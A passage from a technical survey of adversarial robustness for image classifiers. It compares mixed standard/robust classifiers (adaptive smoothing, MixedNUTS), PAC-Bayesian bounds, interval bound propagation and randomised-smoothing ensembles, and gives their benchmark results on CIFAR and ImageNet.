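for every class c, where α is the weight on the robust network. They mix probabilities instead of raw scores because probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits the damage a fooled standard network can do. They also tried trusting each network less where its gradient was large, but a fixed weight worked best. To attack the mixture, they convert its probabilities back to scores by taking logarithms, which avoids the double softmax that spoiled several tests of Bayesian networks.

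Suppose the robust network correctly predicts class y, and let i be any other class. The mixture's preference for y over i is

p_mix(y) − p_mix(i) = (1 − α) · [p_std(y) − p_std(i)] + α · [p_rob(y) − p_rob(i)]

At worst, the standard network gives i a probability of 1 and y a probability of 0, so the first bracket is −1. The second bracket is at least the robust network's confidence margin m, the gap between its top two classes. The whole expression is therefore at least −(1 − α) + αm, and the mixture keeps the right answer whatever the standard network does if

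m ≥ (1 − α)/α

For α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, and an attacker makes the standard network certain of "dog", the mixture gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.44 and is still right. If the robust network gives "cat" only 0.5 and "dog" still 0.3, the mixture gives "cat" 0.40 and "dog" 0.44 and is wrong. The mixture is robust only if the robust network's margin stays above the threshold for every perturbation within the budget.

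If α is below ½, the threshold is above 1, which no margin can reach. For example, with α = 0.4, a fooled standard network adds 0.6 to the wrong class, while the robust network can add at most 0.4 to the right one.

The same threshold decides whether the standard network can correct the robust network's mistakes on clean pictures. Suppose α is 0.8 again and the standard network is certain of the right answer, "cat". If the robust network gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4, the mixture gives "cat" 0.52 and "dog" 0.40, so the standard network corrects the error. If the robust network gives "dog" 0.7 and "cat" 0.2, its lead of 0.5 is above the threshold and the mixture stays wrong. (The lead that matters here is over the correct class. This can be larger than the confidence margin if the correct class comes third or lower.)

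A good α therefore sets the threshold above most of the robust network's margins on clean images it misclassifies, and below most of its margins on attacked images it classifies correctly. Such an α exists only if the robust network is less confident on the first set of images than on the second.

### Confidence when right and when wrong

The evidence for this is fairly good. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, measured the average confidence margins of two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10:

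| Network | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | AutoAttack, right | AutoAttack, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.982 | 0.698 | never right | 0.986 |
| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust network's average margin was 0.774 when it was right under attack and 0.434 when it was wrong on clean pictures. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. An α of about 0.73 would put the threshold at 0.378, which would let a confident standard network correct up to half of the robust network's clean mistakes. At least half of the robust network's right answers under attack would be far above that threshold. The standard network, by contrast, was about as confident when it was fooled as when it was right.

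As α rose past ½, the mixture's accuracy under 20-step PGD jumped from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of the robust network's accuracy. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later checked robust networks from eight sources, with various architectures and training losses, and found that all of them had larger margins for right answers than for wrong ones.

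A fixed mixture also compares well with adjusting the TRADES weight, and changing α needs no retraining. Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNet-34-10s, one trained with a TRADES weight of 0 and the other with a weight of 6. One setting of α gave about 89.2% clean accuracy and 53.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and another gave about 92.5% and 50%. TRADES networks trained with intermediate weights did clearly worse. The later paper repeated the comparison with a stronger attack on 1,000 images, and the mixtures still did better.

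### A separate weight for each picture

Ideally, α would be low for clean pictures and high for attacked ones. For this purpose, adaptive smoothing adds a third network, the mixing network, which sets α for each picture.

Bai and colleagues prove that some rule for choosing α makes the mixture right whenever either network is right. But the rule in their proof gives all the weight to the standard network exactly when that network is right, which requires knowing the correct label. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network could learn such a rule.

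Their mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that receives internal features from both classifiers. Its design comes from an earlier detector of adversarial inputs. Attackers had defeated that detector by targeting it and the classifier together. To guard against this, the mixing network was trained on attacks that were also designed to lower α, while the two classifiers stayed fixed.

Training only for correct final answers would have made the mixing network rely too heavily on the robust network. One robust network was right on 93.0% of attacked training pictures but only 45.6% of attacked test pictures. Bai and colleagues therefore added a loss that trained the mixing network to favour the appropriate classifier, and gave more weight to pictures that the mixture got wrong.

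The choice of training attacks made a large difference. These are results on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where the last column is AutoAttack with an extra component that tries to lower α:

| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the mixing network's gradient | 84.0% | 30.6% | 23.8% |
| PGD with all gradients | 84.0% | 34.5% | 26.2% |
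| The two PGD attacks from AutoAttack | 80.9% | 38.9% | 32.8% |

The robust network alone had 69.2% clean accuracy and 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the best training, the mixture gained 11.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.2 points of robust accuracy. With the weakest training, it lost 13 points of robust accuracy. Stronger training attacks also helped on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy still fell from 53.1% to 42.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.5%. The mixing network had learned to recognise particular attacks, so a new kind of attack could fool it more often.

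For their main results, Bai and colleagues limited this risk by keeping α between 0.96 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and at or above 0.815 on CIFAR-100. Even an attacker with full control of the mixing network could then raise the threshold only to about 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100.

The mixing network seems to add less than mixing itself does. On CIFAR-10, with α adjusted to give 90% clean accuracy, a fixed weight gave 52.6% accuracy under PGD and the mixing network gave 55.1%.

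### Reshaping the robust network's confidence

MixedNUTS drops the mixing network and instead widens the gap between the robust network's confident and unconfident answers. It combines trained networks without changing their weights, so it is not a training method. Any robustness comes from the adversarial training of the robust network.

It first replaces the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. When an attack succeeds against the standard network, the wrong class already has a probability close to 1, so this change hardly strengthens the attack. But it gives the network more influence on clean images that it classifies correctly with a probability below 1.

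Next, MixedNUTS rescales the robust network's scores for each picture to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then changes each rescaled score z to

z′ = s · sign(u) · |u|ᵖ, where u = GELU(z + c)

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and moves most negative ones close to zero. The number c sets the cut-off, the power p stretches large scores more than small ones, and s sets the overall scale. Softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities.

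The fitted values for CIFAR-10 were s = 5, p = 4 and c = −1.1. If one class has a rescaled score of 3 and the other nine have −0.33, the reshaping raises the confidence margin from 0.73 to almost exactly 1. If four classes compete with scores of 1.35, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.1, and the rest have about −0.82, the margin falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The fitted α was 0.999, which gives the standard network a thousandth of the weight and sets the threshold at about 0.001. The standard network can still decide the second case because the margin there is below that threshold.

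To choose the parameters, Bai and colleagues attacked the robust network on 1,000 images, looking for the perturbation that left the smallest margin. They then tried 512 combinations of s, p and c. For each, they set α so that 98.5% of the correct answers under attack stayed above the threshold for the CIFAR datasets, and 99% for ImageNet. They kept the combination that left the fewest mistakes on clean images above that threshold. The search took less than ten seconds on a laptop. The attack took about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100 and just under three hours for ImageNet.

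The 1,000 pictures used for fitting came from the test data, but this seems to have done little harm because only four numbers were fitted. On CIFAR-100, the mixture was slightly more accurate on the pictures not used for fitting. On ImageNet, its accuracy on those pictures was 1.4 points lower when they were clean and 2.9 points lower under attack, which could be chance or mild overfitting.

### Accuracy on three datasets

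For each dataset, the MixedNUTS experiments used the most robust network on RobustBench at the time. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in an adaptive version for MixedNUTS:

| Dataset | Standard network | Robust network | Adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
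| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | not given | 81.48% / 58.50% |

Adaptive smoothing used a slightly different robust network on CIFAR-10, with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

MixedNUTS did best on CIFAR-100, where it gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy, about half the gap to the standard network, and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.4 points of robust accuracy, and on ImageNet it gained 2.6 and lost 1.1, closing a little over a third of the clean accuracy gap in each case. Compared with MixedNUTS, adaptive smoothing had 2.1 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but 3.1 points less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was almost the same, and its robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

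Reshaping accounts for much of the gain on CIFAR-100. On 1,000 images, MixedNUTS had 82.8% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% for a plain mixture. Replacing the standard network's probabilities with a single vote added only 0.3 points of robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

Some of the clean accuracy also comes from extra data. The standard network for both CIFAR datasets was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. Mixing is a convenient way to use such a network without repeating its training with adversarial examples. But the gain would probably be smaller with a standard network trained on the same data as the robust one.

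When the MixedNUTS paper appeared, its classifiers ranked third for robustness on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and second on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet leaderboards. The leaders in Bunzel's 2026 comparison are more robust than MixedNUTS by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 3 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS is 8 points more accurate than the leader on clean images. A mixture can use any robust network, so a mixture that included these newer models might do better.

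Bunzel's smallest clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10, 4.27 points, is credited to MixedNUTS but seems to belong to adaptive smoothing. The best standard model has 99.50% accuracy, so a 4.27-point gap means an accuracy of 95.23%, which matches adaptive smoothing. MixedNUTS has 95.19% accuracy, which would be a gap of 4.31 points. The smallest gap on CIFAR-100, 10.87 points, also matches adaptive smoothing, but the smallest on ImageNet, 9.52 points, matches MixedNUTS.

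The smallest CIFAR-10 gap Bunzel reports between a robust model and a standard network of matched architecture, 0.11 points, also appears to be for adaptive smoothing. This gap understates the loss of clean accuracy from mixing, because the matched network has 95.34% accuracy and the standard network inside the mixture has 98.50%. Adaptive smoothing is 3.3 points less accurate than the standard network it contains.

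Both methods run two networks for every picture. Compared with the robust network alone, MixedNUTS needs 25% more computation on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet. It also roughly doubles the number of weights to store. To test whether size explained the gain, Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network with as many weights and operations as the mixture. The larger network did no better than the original, but they suspect that the training schedule didn't suit it. The test therefore doesn't show whether a well-trained single network of that size could match the mixture.

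### How strong were the attacks?

Mixed classifiers give the same answer each time they see the same input, so RobustBench can include them. But parts of MixedNUTS block gradients, because the standard network's vote doesn't change under small perturbations and the reshaping function is nearly flat for low scores. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smoother substitute that uses the standard network's ordinary probabilities and mostly unreshaped outputs from the robust network. AutoAttack used the substitute's gradients to create adversarial images and tested them on the real classifier.

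The attack was somewhat stronger when its gradient could mostly go around the reshaping function instead of having to pass entirely through it. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy from 42.97% to 41.80%. When the gradient had to pass through the function, the gradient-free Square Attack fooled the classifier on 12 pictures that the gradient attacks had missed, a sign of gradient masking. It found no such pictures once the gradient could go around. Another version of the attack, which computed its loss from the real classifier but its gradients from the substitute, was slightly weaker on all three datasets.

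For adaptive smoothing, the attacker had the gradients of all three networks. Adding the attack component designed to lower α reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 points when the mixing network had been trained on AutoAttack's PGD attacks.

These adaptive attacks came from the methods' own developers, and an outsider might find stronger ones. OODRobustBench, a separate benchmark, tested a mixed classifier against kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. Bai and colleagues report that the mixture was more robust than the robust network it contains and every other model tested. But this test measures how well robustness carries over to other threats, and doesn't replace an attack designed to break the mixture.

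A better attack on MixedNUTS would still have to push the robust network's reshaped margin below the threshold, which limits what it could achieve. It is uncertain how many more pictures this would affect. Bai and colleagues set the parameters using an attack on the robust network before reshaping. On CIFAR-100, they also attacked the reshaped network and found smaller margins. With these margins, they would have had to lower the threshold to keep 98.5% of the right answers above it, which would have left 66.7% of clean mistakes impossible to correct, up from 50.0%.

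The measured robust accuracies also fell 0.2 to 0.5 points short of the targets used for fitting, which confirms that the fitting procedure is slightly optimistic. A useful independent test would minimise the reshaped margin directly while pushing the standard network towards the robust network's second-ranked class.

### A certified radius

The margin condition can also give a mathematical guarantee, called a certified radius: a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. It requires a limit on how fast the robust network's probabilities can change. Let L_c be the most that the probability of class c can change per unit of distance. A perturbation of length r can then reduce the lead of class y over class i by at most (L_y + L_i) · r. The mixture's answer is safe as long as the remaining lead is at least (1 − α)/α, which gives

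r = min over i ≠ y of [ p_rob(y) − p_rob(i) − (1 − α)/α ] / (L_y + L_i)

Randomised smoothing provides such a limit by averaging a network's predictions over Gaussian noise added to the picture. With a noise standard deviation of σ, L is √(2/π)/σ in the ℓ2 norm, or about 0.8 when σ is 1. If the smoothed network gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, its lead is 0.65 and its own certified radius is 0.65/1.6, or about 0.41. With α = 0.8, the mixture's certified radius is (0.65 − 0.25)/1.6, or 0.25.

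Bai and colleagues also derive a tighter formula for smoothed networks:

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(α·p₁) − Φ⁻¹(α·p₂ + 1 − α) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed network's top two probabilities, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In the example, this gives a radius of about 0.94 for the smoothed network alone and 0.41 for the mixture.

Mixing always shortens the radius for a given robust network, but the extra clean accuracy allows the use of a network smoothed with more noise. Bai and colleagues compared such mixtures on CIFAR-10 with less heavily smoothed networks that had the same clean accuracy. Under the first formula, the mixture certified more pictures at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under the tighter formula, the smoothed network alone could certify more pictures, so the mixture's advantage depended partly on using a loose bound. Bai and colleagues suggest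 that smoothed networks are often right but unconfident under large perturbations, which makes them poorly suited to mixing with a standard network.

The guarantee also covers only pictures that the robust network classifies correctly. When the standard network corrects the robust network's mistake on a clean picture, the new answer has no certified radius, because nothing limits how quickly the standard network's output can change as the picture changes. The adversarially trained networks behind the main results have no proven limit on L, so their robust accuracies are only measurements under attack.

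## Training towards a provable bound

Measured robust accuracy can fall under a better attack, but a mathematical guarantee still holds. Some methods therefore train a distribution over networks, or an ensemble, to make such a guarantee as strong as possible.

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for two different results. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the classifier's label for one particular picture. A generalisation bound proves that the classifier's average error on future pictures is probably below a certain figure, but it doesn't identify which of those pictures are safe.

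### Bounds on average error

PAC-Bayesian theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives bounds on average error for a distribution over classifiers. One chooses a prior P before seeing the data and a second distribution Q afterwards. With m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √( [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)] / 2m )

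Here error(Q) is the average error of a classifier drawn at random from Q. People call Q the posterior, but it need not come from Bayes' rule, as *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) points out. The bound holds for every Q at once, so training can look for the Q that minimizes the right-hand side.

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term adds 3.4 percentage points to the bound if Q equals P, and 10.6 points if the KL distance is 100. The distance is usually much larger for neural networks. In the earlier Adv-BNN example, it was about 876,000 for a million weights. With 50,000 training images, the square-root term would be about 3, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

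The bound also extends to a majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the voters (by weight) are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average voter's.

### Sampling the perturbations

For robust error, the bound would have to cover the worst perturbation of every picture, which nobody can compute for a majority vote of this kind. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, replace it with perturbations drawn at random from a chosen distribution. They bound the error on a single draw and the chance that at least one of n draws causes an error. These are related as follows:

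error on one draw ≤ error on the worst of n draws ≤ true worst-case error

An upper bound on either of the first two is therefore not an upper bound on the third. Viallard and colleagues also prove that the gap between the first and the third is at most the total variation distance between the sampled pictures and the worst-case ones. But calculating that distance requires the worst perturbations, which are unknown.

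Their training has two steps. The first uses about 7,000 pictures to train a set of decision trees and a prior over them, attacking the trees' majority vote in every batch. The second uses 5,000 other pictures and changes only the weight of each tree's vote to minimise the bound on attacked pictures. The KL distance can stay small because there are few trees and the prior is already good.

To sample a perturbation, they run 20 steps of PGD and add a little uniform noise. These are the results for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with an ℓ2 budget of 1:

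| Perturbations in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on sampled perturbations | Guaranteed accuracy on sampled perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 42.3% |
| Uniform noise | 99.5% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 64.5% |
| PGD with noise | 99.4% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 93.5% |

Adversarial training raised guaranteed accuracy by 51 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. Guaranteed accuracy was 86.3% for the worst of 100 draws.

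Viallard and colleagues say that their bounds guarantee the usual worst-case error too, because the error under PGD was always lower than the bound. But PGD gives only a lower estimate of worst-case error. In the first row, the sampled perturbations caused more errors than PGD, so PGD must have missed some, unless the added noise pushed some perturbations over the budget. The sampled attacks also target the vote under the prior, because the perturbations can't depend on the data used for the bound, whereas a real attacker would target the final vote.

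*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* bounds the worst-case loss for linear regression, though the bounds are loose. On real data, its robust posterior always did better under attack than the ordinary posterior, and with some priors it also did better on clean data.

### A penalty on correlated weights

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a PAC-Bayesian bound to design a training penalty. Earlier bounds of this type add independent Gaussian noise to each weight. The *S2O* bound allows the noise to be correlated and becomes tighter as the correlations shrink.

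Suppose two weights have correlation r. Their correlation matrix R has ones on the diagonal and r elsewhere. The bound contains −ln det R, which is 0 when r is 0 and 1.66 when r is 0.9. The bound also grows with the largest eigenvalues of related matrices. Computing these quantities at every training step would take too long, so Jin and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared entries of R instead. This sum is 2 when r is 0 and 3.62 when r is 0.9.

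Estimating R for a real network takes another approximation. A Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix. For one layer, this inverse splits approximately into two factors, and S2O keeps only the one that depends on the layer's inputs. Each training step attacks a batch, records the inputs to the last layer for the clean and attacked pictures, and averages their products in pairs. It then inverts each of the two resulting matrices and rescales it to have ones on the diagonal, giving A. The loss is

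adversarial loss + α · ( ‖A_clean‖² + ‖A_attacked‖² )

where ‖A‖² is the sum of squared entries. This adds about 20% to the training time and still produces a single network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. AWP is a method that also perturbs the weights during training to raise the loss.

| Training | Without S2O | With S2O |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD training | 82.4% / 47.1% | 83.7% / 48.3% |
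| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.0% / 52.7% | 85.7% / 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES and AWP | 85.0% / 56.2% | 86.0% / 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES and AWP | 60.3% / 28.5% | 64.2% / 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, a million synthetic pictures | 88.6% / 61.0% | 88.9% / 61.4% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, and robust accuracy rose in all but one. PGD exaggerates the gains in robustness. In the third row, accuracy rose by 1.5 points under PGD but fell by 0.3 under AutoAttack. For the small network with α at 0.3, the default in most of the other experiments, accuracy was 1.5 points higher under PGD but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack than with no penalty. The gain in the last row is small and may not come from the penalty, since the S2O network also had five extra passes of fine-tuning.

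The theorem gives no guarantee for the networks tested, because it covers fully connected ReLU networks under ℓ2 attacks, while the experiments use convolutional networks and vision transformers, mostly under ℓ∞ attacks. It also leaves a constant unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate a numerical bound. The link between the penalty and the bound is approximate. Jin and colleagues prove it only for matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all equal, support it with simulations of small matrices, and apply the penalty to one layer. S2O is best judged as a regulariser motivated by the theorem, and it seems to help a little.

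### Certificates from propagated intervals

Adv-BNN trains a Bayesian network on perturbations found by PGD, which may not be the worst ones. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead trains on a provable limit to the damage a perturbation can do. The limit is computed with interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network.

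Suppose two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron computes twice the first minus the second. Its value is 0.5 at the centre and can move by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1), so it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The next layer treats that range in the same way. At the end, the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others give a lower limit, p_worst, on the right class's probability. For each sampled network, training then minimises

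−log( λ · p_clean + (1 − λ) · p_worst )

plus the usual KL penalty, with λ = 0.25. If p_clean is 0.9 and p_worst is 0.5, the mixture is 0.6. The limit is differentiable, so it works with variational inference, HMC and SWAG.

Certifying an image after training requires two kinds of average over the sampled networks: the average lower bound on the correct class's score, and the average upper bound on each other class's score. If the correct class's lower bound exceeds all the other classes' upper bounds, no perturbation within the budget can change the averaged prediction. This guarantee holds for a fixed set of sampled networks, but if the classifier draws new ones for each query, the certificate becomes a statistical estimate.

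With SWAG, Wicker and colleagues certified about 75% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, with clean accuracy similar to that of PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they certified about 50% at a budget of 1/255, with clean accuracy of around 60%. This budget is an eighth of the usual one, and the network had only two convolutional layers.

On MNIST, networks trained on PGD examples kept about 80% accuracy under PGD attack, but interval propagation could not certify any of their predictions. This doesn't prove that the networks were vulnerable, because the intervals are often much too wide. For example, if two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Training on the intervals makes them tighter, but probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

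Later methods can certify a Bayesian network regardless of how it was trained. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the probability that a network drawn at random from the posterior is safe from the safety of the decision based on the whole posterior. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) reports bounds up to four orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier methods, with similar gains in speed.

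### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which gave the mixed classifier its certified radius, works with much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and outputs the class with the most votes. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one and the vote shares can't change much.

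If the winning class has a share of at least p, and p is above ½, the label is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, a share of 80% gives a radius of 0.42 and a share of 90% gives 0.64. The usual procedure picks the leading class from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 more to find a p that is correct with 99.9% confidence. If p isn't above ½, the classifier abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.9 at this noise level.

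*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) shows why an ensemble enlarges the radius. A network's lead for the right class varies between noisy copies of an input, and a copy votes for the wrong class whenever the lead drops below zero. Averaging the scores of several networks keeps the mean lead the same but reduces the variance of the lead, by the same formula as for ordinary ensembles.

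Suppose there are two classes and the lead is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The right class then wins 84% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.5. If ten networks' leads have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of 0.74, which raises the share to 91% and the radius to 0.67. Using more noisy copies with one network doesn't raise the share. It only measures the same 84% more precisely. In an example from Horváth and colleagues, an ensemble of 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%.

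They tested ten ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. "Noise" in the table means ordinary training on noisy pictures, "consistency" adds a penalty for predictions that change with the noise, and "SmoothAdv" trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. The last three columns give the share of pictures certified at each ℓ2 radius:

| Training | Networks | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
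| Noise | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Noise | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Averaging helped most with the simplest training, where it raised both clean and certified accuracy. The gains with SmoothAdv were small for a test on 500 pictures. Size alone doesn't explain the benefit, since three ResNet-20s trained on noise had a larger average certified radius than one ResNet-110 with twice as many weights as all three together. On ImageNet with σ = 1, three ResNet-50s trained for consistency had 44.6% clean accuracy and certified 37.2% of pictures at a radius of 1.

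The certified networks have much lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, which average 91.8% clean accuracy and 76.4% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, and the best ensemble certified only 25.0% of images at a radius of 1.75.

Certification is also slow, because running ten networks on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture takes a million passes. Horváth and colleagues speed it up for cases where the user needs only a particular radius. They start with 100 copies and take more only if the result is still uncertain, and they skip the last five networks if the first five agree. Together these changes made certification 67 times faster at a radius of 0.25 and 12 times faster at 1.5, with no loss of certified accuracy. A certificate still has a small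 chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1% according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which considers even that too high for security-critical uses.

### Recent smoothing methods

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) gives each ensemble member a different noise level in training. With a base level of 0.5, the members' levels fall between 0.25 and 0.75. Each member learns from another network's softened probabilities instead of hard labels, and members with higher certified accuracy can get more weight in the vote. The paper reports higher average certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, especially at larger radii. Part of the design deliberately obscures gradients. This would be a bad sign in a defence tested only by attacks, but it does not affect the certificate, which depends only on the vote shares.

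*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the sampling by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. The result presumably depends on how well the linear approximation fits the network.

In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) combine the two kinds of guarantee. Their classifier takes a majority vote over predictions made with noise added to both the weights and the pictures. They prove a PAC-Bayesian bound on its average error that holds even when an attacker perturbs each picture within a certified radius. Both the bound and the radius depend on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, so they add a penalty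 that keeps these norms small. The theorem covers two-class problems and fully connected networks, and it leaves a constant unspecified, as does the theorem behind S2O.
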